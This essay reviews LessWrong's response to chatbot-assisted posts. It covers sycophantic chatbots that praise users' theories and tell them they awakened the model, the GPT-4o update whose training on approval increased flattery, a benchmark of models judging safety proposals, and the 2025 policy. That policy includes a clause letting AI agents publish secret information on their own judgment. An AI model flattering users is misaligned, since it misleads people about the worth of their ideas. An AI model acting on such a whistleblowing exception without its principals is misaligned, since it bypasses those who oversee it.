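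The same reasoning suggests that the length of a conversation matters, though JustisMills does not discuss it. A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After fifty enthusiastic messages, another is more likely to follow than a sudden objection. If the chatbot keeps notes from earlier conversations, it has many of these clues before the user types anything. This may be why eggsyntax's warning signs include long conversations and a chatbot with a memory.

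A model can do all this without deceiving anyone. JustisMills guesses that it is matching the user's mood, but calls the matter an open empirical question. A commenter under the essay similarly said that chatbots tell so many users they were the first to awaken the chatbot because the claim suits the story. The models of the time had no record of recent conversations with other users, so they had no information about who was first.

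### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months before JustisMills wrote the essay, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had unintentionally tested the essay's claim about approval. It updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users quickly noticed that the model now praised almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, which had weakened the signal that previously kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy.

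The flattery increased when OpenAI gave users' approval more weight and decreased when it restored the old version, as JustisMills's explanation would predict. But the update contained several changes, so the effect of users' approval can't be isolated. The evidence on memory is weaker. OpenAI said a chatbot's memory of the user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

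This update can't be the main reason for LessWrong's problem. It came too late to explain the jump in rejected posts in March, which others have blamed on earlier versions of GPT-4o. The 320 submissions of June 2025 arrived more than a month after OpenAI withdrew the update. Either people were still finishing theories they had begun in the spring, or the ordinary versions of these chatbots were agreeable enough to encourage such posts.

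### Asking for brutal honesty

Many users know that chatbots flatter, and try to prevent it by asking for harsh criticism. JustisMills thinks this is unlikely to help. The words "brutally honest" are another clue about what the user wants, so the model writes a severe review, much as it would have answered a hopeful message with a kind one.

Suppose a chatbot praises 90 out of 100 good ideas and 90 out of 100 bad ones. When users ask it to be brutal, it praises only 10 out of 100 of each. The reviews now sound much more rigorous, but an author can't learn from either version whether an idea is good, because the chatbot praises good and bad ideas equally often. The instruction made the chatbot stricter but no better at telling them apart. If it could tell them apart even a little, strictness might be useful, because its rare praise would then be evidence that an idea is good.

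A chatbot's praise is useful only if it is related to the quality of the idea. JustisMills calls the two "totally uncorrelated", but also writes that a chatbot will call any idea good if it is more coherent than a 3 out of 10. These claims don't quite fit together. If the second is right, praise would help rule out the very worst ideas, but it would be far too weak as evidence to identify a breakthrough.

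The essay supports both claims only with personal experience. One commenter complained that it read like two posts stitched together, because its evidence about mental illness did little to support its advice about writing and research. The criticism is fair, because the cases of people who came to believe they had awakened a chatbot show only that the flattery can be powerful. They don't show how often a chatbot would have praised a good idea less, or a bad one more.

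JustisMills thinks a chatbot's comments on a draft can be useful. He planned to show this essay to several models, expecting them to call it insightful and make up some criticisms, but also hoping they would catch real typos and lazy inferences. An author can check objections like these against the text, whatever led the model to make them. If a chatbot says that an equation adds metres to seconds, the author can look at the equation to see whether it does. An overall verdict, such as that the theory is important, gives the author nothing to check.

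### Judging safety proposals without an author to please

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. This format tests judgement separately from generosity, because even a model that tends to praise everything has to choose one. Nobody in the conversation claims either proposal as their own, so there is also no hopeful author to encourage.

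The team began with 93 research proposals people had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what questions might have prompted these proposals, added some questions of their own, and had the same model write new proposals in reply. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, then scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

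Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest comparisons, in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that researchers outside that discussion would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

Guessing would give 50% agreement. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models for general tasks, but scored close to chance here.

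Even the 60% is barely distinguishable from luck. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between 40% and 60% about 19 times in 20. If all 19 models had guessed independently, there would be a roughly two in five chance of at least one reaching 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing. It improved by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when it scored the proposals one at a time.

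Several of the 19 models, including Opus 5, came out after Fable 5 but did no better, and all of them scored within the range that guessing would produce. With so few pairs, even the lowest score, 41%, could be due to chance rather than a systematic preference for worse proposals. But if this kind of judgement closely tracked general ability, at least one of the later models would probably have outscored Fable 5.

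### What the models got wrong

Some errors came from the order of the proposals rather than their content. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of a pair, the probability that a model gave to each proposal moved by up to 25 percentage points. Several models scored higher when shown examples of the researchers' preferences, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

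Another error is closer to the one JustisMills describes. The models gave proposals too much credit for answering the question they were written to answer, despite instructions not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on how well they answered it, versus 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If this figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 was right on only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs.

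Authors of grand theories may run into the same problem. They often ask a chatbot whether their theory solves a problem they defined themselves, and the theory usually does, because they defined the problem to suit it. A model that gives too much weight to whether a theory solves the stated problem will rate the theory highly even if the model has no tendency to flatter.

### How much better the researchers were

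The researchers were unreliable judges when they scored proposals alone. Baig and colleagues found that they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure rose to 68% for judgements they made after discussion and held with strong confidence, and rose further when the team excluded close calls. The 77% therefore describes researchers who had talked to a colleague and were comparing proposals that at least one expert found clearly unequal. The models had no such discussion, which may explain some of the gap.

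Recordings of the discussions show the reasons for many of the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Others were real disagreements, with researchers expecting different results from a technique in 23% of cases and weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently in another 21%. They had about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion. LessWrong's moderators face similar difficulties, so it is unsurprising that they disagreed over whether some of the chatbot-assisted experiments of early 2026 were legitimate.

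The labels also record researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed. All ten researchers came from two organisations in the field, and Baig and colleagues caution that the researchers' views may not be typical. A model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally have been right.

### From safety proposals to grand theories

*TASTE* gives someone with a new alignment framework a good reason to ignore a chatbot's verdict on it. The models could barely rank ideas in this field even when there was no author to flatter, and in a long, friendly conversation, flattery would make their verdicts even less reliable.

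The benchmark does not show that praise and quality are completely unrelated, because every proposal came from the same capable model and had passed several rounds of selection before the researchers saw it. Telling two respectable proposals apart is harder than noticing that a theory never defines its main terms. Models that fail at the harder task might still reject many of the posts in LessWrong's log if a stranger showed them the text and asked for an assessment.

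One experiment could measure both faults. Researchers would collect rejected breakthrough claims and sound papers on similar subjects, then ask a model to rate each text twice, once as the user's own work and once as someone else's. They would measure flattery by comparing the two sets of ratings, and judgement by comparing the ratings of the sound papers with those of the rejected claims. Repeating the experiment at the end of long conversations would show whether either fault gets worse.

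Other studies suggest that models also have trouble judging and producing research ideas outside AI safety. In 2025, *TastyBench* had models read summaries of pairs of papers and predict which paper would gain citations faster. The models did poorly, but they are now old, and the benchmark's developers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of good research.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals, written by six models that had read the literature up to 2025, with the papers that people published in 2026. Experts who did not know which were which rated the models' proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for the chance of success, and the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. A chatbot can therefore make a theory look like good research much more easily than it can make the theory good. If the theory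 is also unlike anything in the literature, it is more likely to be weak than to be something everyone else has missed.

### Where someone can check the answer

*TASTE* is a poor guide to fields where results can show whether an idea was right. A model can test a program or proof it has written and try again, and developers can train it on correct answers. There is no such correction for judging safety proposals or developing a theory of consciousness.

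JustisMills warned in 2025 that models know the basics of almost every field but become unreliable near the frontier, where an original idea has to be tested. That warning is out of date in mathematics. Baig and colleagues themselves cite an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

Working in a field where claims can be checked helps an author only if somebody checks them. A model that can find a correct proof may still approve a user's faulty one, particularly if the user is excited about it and asks only for help with the wording. A commenter on JustisMills's essay suggested a check that needs no expert. The commenter said that anyone whose chatbot claims a new power should use it to predict something, and try to turn the price of a cup of coffee into a large sum on prediction markets.

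### The objection about consciousness

The commenter from AE Studio, the company that studies whether AI could be conscious, thought the essay assumed an answer to the question raised by claims that a chatbot has awakened. Nobody knows whether current models can have experiences under any conditions. The commenter accepted that delusion and careless thinking explain part of what users report, but found it at least as plausible that something strange was happening in some conversations and that the people who came across it lacked the training to describe it properly.

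JustisMills agreed that it would be strange to dismiss the possibility that models have experiences, and denied only that special conversations with ordinary users awaken them. If a model has experiences at all, it probably has them just as much while helping a student find the diagonal of a cube.

This reply holds even if the models turn out to be conscious. Training on approval would lead a chatbot to describe an awakening to a user who wanted one, whether or not it felt anything, so the description is poor evidence either way. Another commenter compared such descriptions to Tom Hanks playing a castaway in a film. Hanks has an inner life, but his performance is a poor way to learn about it.

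The AE Studio commenter was not fully convinced that a homework question and a conversation about awakening must be alike. Asking models to reason step by step began as a way of wording requests, and it changed how well they performed. Some kinds of self-referential conversation might likewise put a model into an unusual internal state. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's internal activity in these conversations with its activity in suitable control conversations, which the commenter admitted would be difficult.

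AE Studio's experiment with deception-related features did not settle the question either. JustisMills took the result as evidence that models claiming to be conscious are not lying. One commenter replied that the features might change which character the model plays, and another had trouble getting a Llama model to say it was conscious.

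## The March 2025 policy and its enforcement

LessWrong's first policy on LLM writing covers how people may use a language model to write on any subject. It does not mention grand theories, awakened chatbots or flattery, so a moderator can reject a post without working out what is wrong with its theory of consciousness. But the policy also applies to people with good ideas who had a model help with the prose, and some of the hardest disputes were about their posts.

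### What authors had to do

The main rule is that people should not submit unedited or lightly edited model text. They may use a model as a writing or research assistant, but they must add significant value beyond what it produced, meet a high standard of quality and vouch for everything in the result.

The policy then gives a rough guideline for anyone who uses a model to help with writing. Authors should spend at least one minute on every 50 words, so a 1,500-word post needs at least half an hour. They should leave out anything they can't verify, haven't verified or don't understand, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant.

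The policy describes one minute per 50 words as enough time to read the text several times and edit it significantly. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about 19 minutes to read a 1,500-word post three times, which leaves 11 minutes for changes. That is a low minimum. Style is the only part of the guideline that anyone can judge from the text alone. Only the author knows whether they spent the minimum time, and a moderator can't tell whether the author checked or understood the claims without finding an error or asking.

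The discussion under the policy soon showed how much a text's acceptance depended on its style. One commenter pointed out that someone could type a vague prompt, proofread the resulting essay and apparently meet the requirements. Another replied that such an essay would almost certainly fail, because models write in their usual style by default. A different user asked about two of their own comments from the same thread, one written with Claude's help, which had 13 upvotes, and one written alone, which had 1. A moderator preferred the one written alone. The moderator thought the other comment probably met the remaining requirements but failed on style and might well have earned a warning.

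### Gwern's earlier proposal

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* (2024), the essayist Gwern proposed that LessWrong require people to improve any text a model wrote or edited before posting it, unless they are presenting it as a sample of the model's writing. They would have to check that any references the model supplied exist and support the claims, and that any edits it made improved the draft. Gwern objected to people pasting in answers that any reader could have got from their own chatbot, but did not want to ban AI and still hoped it would make people better writers.

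According to a later note on the proposal, LessWrong's policy dates from 24 March 2025 and takes a similar approach. Both the policy and the proposal require an author to do real work on text written by a model, and exempt labelled samples.

Gwern and LessWrong measure effort differently, however. Gwern thought that an author should never put much less effort into writing a comment than readers put into reading it. If that means all the readers combined, a 1,500-word post with 100 readers would require about ten hours of work. LessWrong requires half an hour for the same post, which is less demanding and much easier to follow. Gwern also complained about essays that degrade into "ChatGPTese", but did not make style a separate test. Under Gwern's rule, an author who had really improved a model's draft could post it even if it still sounded like a model.

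### Text that authors could leave unedited

Authors could put AI-written text in a collapsible section, which stays closed until the reader opens it. If they labelled the section, and the post made sense without it, they did not have to edit the text or worry about its quality. The policy gives the example of someone sharing a conversation they had with a chatbot while researching a topic.

The other exception is for people who write about AI and need to quote it. They must label the quotation and say how they produced it, for instance by naming the model and the prompt. They must be analyzing the quoted text itself, so that their own writing couldn't have replaced it. The rest of the post must be substantive and meet the site's ordinary standard. An author who quotes a chatbot's explanation of a theory to avoid writing one does not qualify.

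### AI agents

One section of the policy directly addresses AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may type and submit the text and be a coauthor. But a human must put substantial thought, effort and time into the content and vouch for it, and the primary author must be an existing human account.

The policy lets an agent post without a human partner in one case, which in effect covers whistleblowing. The agent must have information that is not widely known and must believe, after careful consideration, that publishing it would substantially increase the chance of a good future for humanity. It may then publish even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. The exception is more likely to apply if the agent is the only copy, if its abilities are at or beyond what most experts think possible, and if the public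 doesn't know it exists. An agent that is unsure should contact a moderator.

It does little to help users who pass on messages from ordinary chatbots. *A Direct Petition from Claude 3.5*, for example, is about a public model with many copies, and its request for continuity between conversations reveals no secret.

Some readers were pleased to see a forum address AI agents at all, and others questioned the details. One wanted the exception to cover posts that would benefit animals or AIs themselves. Another thought it already did, because many people care about animals and would be upset if AIs suffered needlessly. A third suggested adding an email address, since companies might block their agents from visiting a page that encourages whistleblowing. An agent could still have learned the address from its training data.

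### When the rule for first-time writers appeared

The LessWrong team added the ban on AI text by first-time writers after publishing the original policy, in a note that also limits the rest of the guidance to established users. A copy of the site's rules from early April 2025 does not contain the ban.

The team probably added the note before March 2026. After that month the old guidance no longer applied to established users either, so there would have been little reason to say that it did. One copy of the page has the note but not the link to the 2026 rules, which also suggests that the note came first.

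The date matters when reviewing old rejections. In the spring of 2025, the published rules still allowed a newcomer to submit a post that a model had helped write, if it met the other conditions. In mid-2025, the usual rejection label still covered work that a model had generated or heavily assisted, which fits the original rule better than a complete ban.

### Sanctions and requests for exemption

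One commenter called the policy unenforceable and said it carried no sanctions. A moderator replied that the team rejects text that looks machine-written, warns its authors, and eventually deletes posts or bans people. The moderator said the team was already doing this for several users a day. According to another reply, authors can't lie to the moderators for long, and a written policy makes the team comfortable banning those it catches.

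People often asked for exceptions because they had ADHD or were writing in a second language. The moderators refused because an author's reason for using a model doesn't improve the text, and they didn't have time to check each request. One non-native speaker objected that they could write good English but relied on a model to check grammar and technical terms, and couldn't guarantee the result wouldn't look AI-written. A moderator called this sad but saw no workable alternative. Another non-native speaker was less sympathetic and suggested risking a few errors or asking a person to read the draft.

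The objection is a good one to the style clause. This writer may have supplied every idea, checked every sentence and spent hours on the text, and could still fail because of how the text sounded. The objection is weaker against the policy as a whole, because exemptions that depended on an author's circumstances would have been hard to check.

### The lawyer's post on banning AGI

In September 2025 a lawyer posted *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people in most kinds of thinking. Some proposals would ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argued that such a ban could not be enforced until it was too late, and that the law needs precise thresholds like those in nuclear treaties. It was the second most upvoted post of its week.

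A moderator named kave wrote that the post did not break the letter of the policy. The lawyer had clearly thought about the subject at length, so kave assumed they had spent plenty of time per word, even though much of the prose seemed to be verbatim model output. But kave was reluctant to engage with the argument because it was hard to tell which claims about the lawyer's experience came from the lawyer. People who might notice an exaggeration while typing it are more likely to think it sounds about right when they read it in a model's draft.

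The lawyer replied that the ideas were their own. A model had written the summary at the top and trimmed and edited the rest, because a reader of an earlier post had found the lawyer too wordy. The lawyer thought it unfair to call this "LLM writing" and asked what the term covered. One reader had listed features, with examples, that made the post read like a model's writing, but the lawyer had typed at least one of the example sentences without help. Another reader did not think the post was a borderline case.

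The post's popularity was one reason kave commented. If the author of a similar post complained about a rejection, kave wanted to be able to reply that the lawyer's post had been borderline and that a moderator had said so at the time. Another reply, apparently from Habryka, who runs the team, confirmed that the lawyer had not broken site policy.

The lawyer contrasted the case with one involving a researcher called Buck, who had recently revealed that Claude wrote much of a story-like post about Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000. Buck had given Claude a detailed outline, an old draft and a sample of earlier writing, then heavily revised the result by hand. kave had disliked the writing but had not noticed that it was AI, and took this as a sign that Buck had kept enough control over the prose. By both writers' accounts, the model wrote more of Buck's post than of the lawyer's. A moderator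 intervened only over the lawyer's post, which read more like a model's writing and had more votes.

The two posts also show that the time guideline was unclear, because the policy doesn't specify whether thinking about a subject or guiding the model counts towards the minute per 50 words. kave was tempted to count only time spent copy-editing the output, but thought Buck's post would then break the rule and wasn't confident that it should.

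The lawyer favoured rewriting the guideline, because a precise document would make moderation look less subjective. kave explained that the team had written the policy largely for flagrant cases, such as people who posted the output of a ChatGPT session, and usually judged problems as they came up. Handling cases this way saves work in advance and lets users dispute one decision without overturning a whole policy. kave accepted that it probably also leads to inconsistency. But an author who wants to follow the rules has to know before posting whether a particular kind of editing is allowed.

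### The post on NATO's military weakness

Habryka was stricter two months later. *NATO is dangerously unaware that its military edge is slipping* argues that NATO has far too few drones and that its way of fighting is out of date. Habryka found the post useful but said the team would have rejected it if it had come from a new user. He asked the author to put text this close to model output in labelled collapsible sections in future.

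The author replied that the facts and structure came from a handwritten draft, which the model had only turned into flowing prose. The author said that removing every trace of AI would take hours and defeat the purpose of using it, and argued that nothing of substance is lost if a person has checked the facts.

Habryka disagreed about what the model had done. In Habryka's experience, a model that turns a draft into prose adds a lot of "facts" of its own. It also adds qualifiers and connecting words, which show how sure the author is and how one claim supports another. Readers can't tell whether these came from the author or the model.

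Habryka also described the moderators' workload. He linked to 12 rejected or rejectable posts from the previous 12 hours and said that the team spent 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming such posts. For a dozen posts, that is 25 to 75 seconds each, which is too little time to judge much besides style. Habryka expected the site to collapse quickly if it allowed this kind of writing without drastic changes to how voting and attention work.

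The author had also asked whether they could label everything they wrote as AI. Habryka answered that few people would read it, and that labelling human writing as AI was also against the rules. Neither label clearly fit text that a model had drafted and a person had then reworked over several rounds, which the author considered the main use of AI in writing. Habryka advised keeping human and AI text separate, and accepted that this would prevent authors from straightforwardly using a model to write their prose.

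When another user cited the policy against the post, the author replied that the policy required 20 minutes for a post of about 1,000 words, and that they had spent at least three hours on drafting alone. They said they had also checked the information as well as they could.

If that account is right, the author easily met the time guideline. The quality of the editing is less clear. The post repeats in consecutive paragraphs that the British army has about 450 of one type of drone, and one commenter listed errors that made the case look stronger than it was. Those errors may have been the author's own, since the facts came from the handwritten draft. Habryka had a much simpler objection under the style clause, because the author admitted leaving the signs of AI in.

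### The verdict of 2026

When LessWrong announced its second policy in March 2026, RobertM wrote that the style clause had made the first policy a "de-facto ban on LLM use". The team had enforced the first policy mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones, which RobertM called bad. A footnote attributed the difference to choices the team had made in setting up its moderation.

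The most likely explanation is that approved users' posts skipped the review queue. To act on one, a moderator had to come across it, suspect that a model had written it, and decide it was worth an argument with a regular user.

In practice, the clause banned prose that people could recognise as a model's. Buck had used Claude heavily and believed the post complied, and a moderator noticed nothing. The NATO author suspected that many regulars used models and that some spent a lot of time removing the signs, which the author found silly. A rule about style gives people a reason to do this, and it is hardest on those who don't know which signs to remove. The replacement policy drops the style clause and requires authors to label text by how much of it a model wrote.

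## Rejecting a post and advising its author

When LessWrong rejects an author's first post, it gives the author one or more of its rejection reasons. The reasons are quite different, so an author who wants to respond needs to know which one to address.

### What the labels assert

The usual label in the mid-2025 copy of LessWrong's moderation log was "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work". With this label, moderators implied that a post broke the rule, but did not claim that its theory was wrong. "Reliant" seems to cover more than prose, since someone could write every sentence themselves and still get the theory from a chatbot.

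"Not obviously not Language Model" is a weaker claim, meaning only that the moderator can't rule out that a model wrote the text. This leaves the author to prove otherwise. One version of the explanation adds that LLMs tend to agree with their users and lack the judgement to evaluate content. It tells people who develop ideas about philosophy, physics or AI in long talks with a chatbot that they most likely won't get approved on those topics, and suggests they try a much narrower one. This may be good advice for someone with a breakthrough claim, but it will baffle an author who never used a chatbot.

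In the label "Insufficient Quality for AI Content", "AI content" means writing about AI, so the label does not accuse anyone of using a model. In the explanation, the moderators recommend a short post built on the author's strongest argument instead of a long, comprehensive essay. They look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence or a contribution to an earlier discussion. This is probably the most useful of the explanations, because it describes a post that the site would accept. Moderators can combine the label with another, and at least one author received it together with "Not obviously not Language Model".

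The label "Difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags" means that the moderator saw some warning signs but did not reach a verdict on whether the idea was sound. In the mid-2025 log, one post with this label proposed a new paradigm for evaluating how AI systems reason. An author in this position should make the argument easier to check, since proving who wrote it would not be enough.

Moderators use the last label, 'Writing seems likely in a "LLM sycophancy trap"', when they infer from a post that a chatbot misled its author, usually without having seen the conversation. It is the label most likely to offend, but also the only one from which authors can learn what may have gone wrong before they began writing.

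People who wrote their post themselves can appeal through Intercom, the site's chat tool. They have to convince the team that they are real people, and the team may still decline the post. The explanations offer this route only for mistakes about authorship, and advise anyone who thinks the moderator misjudged the argument to write a better post. They don't specify what counts as proof of authorship, though dated drafts would presumably help.

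In *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a moderator explained that the team published rejected posts partly because it knew from the start that it would make mistakes. Newcomers can also use the public list as a guide. In *A letter to the Editor*, a new member describes reading the rejected posts to learn what to avoid and being surprised by how many were labeled as LLM writing. The member supported the rule but immediately thought of edge cases.

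### A page to send people to

A stock explanation is unlikely to change a belief someone has built up over weeks with a chatbot, and the moderators had about a minute for each post. In July 2025, Raemon therefore asked for a "canonical post" that could talk these authors out of what Raemon called their delusional state. With such a post, moderators could give a full explanation by pasting a link.

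JustisMills answered with *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, which is much gentler than the request. He begins with the reader's curiosity about a remarkable technology and promises not to be cynical or demeaning about the reader or their AI companion. He then says plainly that the awakening isn't real. At the end he tells rejected authors that he is sorry, that rejection hurts when you are excited to share something, and that he hopes they will stay, read for a while and try again.

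He advises authors to go "cold turkey" by writing the idea themselves without any assistance, including feedback from a model along the way, and then showing the result to other people. He suggests first writing a few sentences to see whether anyone finds the idea interesting. Some authors consider themselves ideas people and want a model to supply the prose. He concedes to them that the best models may write more convincingly than the average person. But he says an unknown author who wants attention has to write much better than average, and readers who recognise a model's style will hold it against them.

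Writing unaided also tests whether the author understands the idea. One commenter explored odd ideas with GPT-4o, which they knew to be very sycophantic, and had Claude criticise the results. They then wrote every word of the post themselves, and it reached 35 karma on LessWrong. They considered writing it themselves crucial, because it showed that they had a coherent idea and had not just found the model's output persuasive.

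Another commenter thought the essay tried to address two audiences, because someone convinced they had awakened a chatbot would hardly ask whether they may use a model for translation, a question the essay answers. JustisMills replied that he was writing for people who are only slightly affected, who use AI as a makeshift colleague and feel vulnerable when they first show their ideas to experts. He would count it as a success if a teenager with nobody to talk to had a post rejected, read the essay and stayed on the site. The moderator who later featured the essay on LessWrong had the site's regulars in mind, thinking that few of them would need the advice but most would soon know somebody who did.

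A third commenter drafted an alternative that gives these authors something to do. In it, the commenter thanks them for wanting to help, grants that their chatbot may be "partly or somewhat conscious", and explains that many others have had the same experience. The commenter suggests that academic readers study earlier alignment theories and write about what their own adds, and that everyone else tell people AI will matter a great deal. This could appeal to users who feel responsible for their chatbot. But the concession about consciousness is disputed, and readers who want to believe their chatbot has awakened may remember little else.

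### Three checks for a breakthrough

The essay on awakening contains little about theories of physics or mathematics, and eggsyntax had recently come across such a case. A chatbot had used a hash function, which turns any input into a short code, to label patterns in the digits of pi. The mathematics and the program were correct, but the patterns were less important than the chatbot claimed. In September 2025 eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, asking authors to put their ideas through three checks.

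For the first check, the author describes the idea in writing to a leading model that has never discussed it, ideally from a new account and at least with all memory turned off. The author uses eggsyntax's prompt to ask how valid and new the project is, whether it is science, art or something else, and whether the mathematics is right. The author also mentions that some people do interesting research with LLMs while others have been fooled, and asks which is the case here. The model must consider several hypotheses, give each a probability and finish with an email to the author.

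A new conversation keeps out earlier messages that would encourage the model to agree. The prompt also doesn't reveal that the user wrote the document, and the email implies that someone else did. Without the email, leaving out the author's identity may not be enough. In *Just complaining about LLM sycophancy filler episode*, a user gave GPT-5 some unfinished notes and asked only for its opinion on "the following essay", and the model's praise began with "Your essay".

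Before they see the answer, authors must also decide how much weight to give it, so that they can't dismiss an unfavorable one afterwards. eggsyntax particularly warns against showing the criticism to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away. The new model may also start to flatter the user once a long discussion reveals what they want.

The second check is an experiment. The author states a specific, quantitative hypothesis and designs a test that could show it to be false. Before collecting any data, they preregister the experiment by publishing the prediction and the planned analysis, which is free on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. If the test would cost too much, they should scale down the hypothesis until they can afford to test it. The check guards against theories too vague to be proved wrong, and against authors deciding what they predicted after seeing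 the results. eggsyntax exempts pure mathematics, which needs a different kind of check.

An idea that passes both checks is still quite likely to be wrong, so the third check is to show it to people. The author writes the shortest and clearest statement they can, explains in one sentence why the result matters, and links to the model's assessment, the preregistration and the raw data. They should ask politely for feedback and leave out claims about their own importance. If nobody answers, they should make the statement shorter and clearer and try again. Other people can find mistakes that the author and the model both missed, but only if they can quickly see what to check.

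But a statement can be too simple. An early version of the essay had a footnote with a letter by GPT-5 introducing Einstein's special relativity to a sceptical reader. A commenter objected that the letter offered to send equations but included none, so it would have been just as easy to write for a false theory. The commenter added that physicists already had precise equations for four of the letter's five claims before Einstein. eggsyntax agreed to drop the footnote. So a short statement needs at least one precise claim that would be hard to make if the theory were wrong.

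### An invented theory

Suppose someone has developed a theory with a chatbot that language models resonate with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, each the sum of the two before it). According to the theory, a prompt with a Fibonacci number of words brings a model into "recursive coherence", and the model begins to understand itself. The evidence is 12 striking conversations.

Before running the first check, the author decides to rewrite the theory if the new model finds a main term without a definition. According to the model's reply, "coherence" has no definition, so no observation could count against the theory. The reply also points out that the author picked the 12 conversations after reading them, and it includes a suggestion to measure something, such as how often a model gets the right answer.

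For the second check, the author therefore predicts that a model will solve more arithmetic problems when the prompt has 89 words, a Fibonacci number, than when it has 90. They register a plan to split 4,000 problems at random into two equal groups and pad the prompts with filler to the right length, and they promise to give up the theory if the gap is less than 5 percentage points. If the model usually solves about 70% of such problems and word count has no effect, the gap will be below about 3 points 19 times in 20. The model solves 76% of the 89-word problems and 70% of the 90-word ones, so the theory passes.

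The author then posts four sentences and the data, and asks what could be wrong. A reader finds in the data that the padding program deleted a number from 160 of the 2,000 longer problems, which made them impossible to solve. That is 8% of them, and losing 8% of the correct answers lowers a score of 76% to about 70%. After the author fixes the problems and repeats the test, the gap disappears.

Preregistration stopped the author from changing the prediction but could not reveal a bug. A commenter from Coordinal, a company that builds AI agents, said the company tells its agents to assume a surprising result comes from a bug and to keep debugging until they find it. Even a real gap would have supported only the claim about arithmetic. The claim that the model understands itself was never tested, and an author who passed the second check could easily forget that.

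### Whether the second check describes science

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, called the second check the weakest part of eggsyntax's essay because it presents one way of doing science as a requirement for an idea to "qualify". Scientists also make observations without a hypothesis, build instruments, and find simpler theories that make the same predictions as current ones. A correct guess about cause and effect can be important without any numbers, and researchers often leave the experiment to others. Steiner worried that readers would feel excluded, as if the standard existed only to win an argument against them.

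Steiner's own standard is at least as demanding. Authors should know the current state of their field, or be able to learn any missing piece without help. They should also have worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. For most chatbot-assisted theories, this means making the idea precise and comparing it with the best current theory on existing data. A new experiment might come later.

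In reply, eggsyntax agreed with most of this but wanted to keep the essay short and help people who had been fooled realise it quickly. Those readers, eggsyntax thought, would assume that their own theory was an exception if the essay acknowledged that science doesn't always need a testable hypothesis. eggsyntax asked for suggestions that would avoid discouraging good work without giving everyone else "a way-too-tempting escape hatch".

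Steiner's standard may already be such a suggestion. The Fibonacci theorist would not be excused by saying that the theory only explains known facts, because they would still have to show that it explains existing test results better than ordinary accounts of prompting do. The standard would also be fairer to theories like Darwin's, another commenter's example, which was valuable at first because it made sense of what naturalists had already seen. But a beginner can't easily judge whether they know a field well enough, whereas they can usually tell whether they have run an experiment.

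A result can also pass the second check without being worth having. One commenter's example was the claim that a particular classroom has 20 people in it, which is new to the literature and easy to test but of no interest to anyone. eggsyntax considered importance too subjective for a short guide, but moderators have to judge it because LessWrong rejects posts that don't make an interesting point.

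### Whether the first check is reliable

The first check is the easiest and probably the one most authors will try, but it depends on a model's judgement. LessWrong's stock explanation says models don't have good enough judgement to evaluate content, and JustisMills tells authors to avoid feedback from models. An author who follows every link from a rejection may therefore read that a chatbot can't assess their idea, and then that they should ask another chatbot to assess it.

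eggsyntax had tried the prompt on only one real case, with two models, when a reader suggested using posts from the rejection log. eggsyntax then picked three. The models gave two of them low marks for scientific validity, or low to moderate at best. They were kinder to the third, a plan for general AI full of technical terms. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted its components but found no reason to think that they would add up to general intelligence. eggsyntax couldn't easily judge this post either and thought the results fairly reasonable.

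However, all three posts had been rejected, so a prompt that made models criticise everything would have done just as well. The test would have been much more informative if it had included a few sound papers by little-known researchers.

One commenter had guessed that the prompt's wording would make models too negative, but concluded from other readers' results that they still flattered. One of these readers tried the prompt on a draft essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan, which the reader called crank-flavoured. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. eggsyntax had also found Gemini too willing to flatter and planned to stop recommending it. The draft was not an ideal test, though, because there is published work on a similar idea, that ageing protects against cancer, as another commenter pointed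 out. Another reader asked GPT-5 Pro to compare several well-known essays with a very long machine-written text that the reader called slop. GPT-5 Pro ranked that text first, though it had classified the same text as the work of a crank when given a different prompt.

Stronger models have since replaced these, but even 2026 models did poorly at ranking safety proposals in the *TASTE* benchmark. But the prompt's task is easier, because eggsyntax mainly wanted to catch obvious errors, such as adding quantities in different units.

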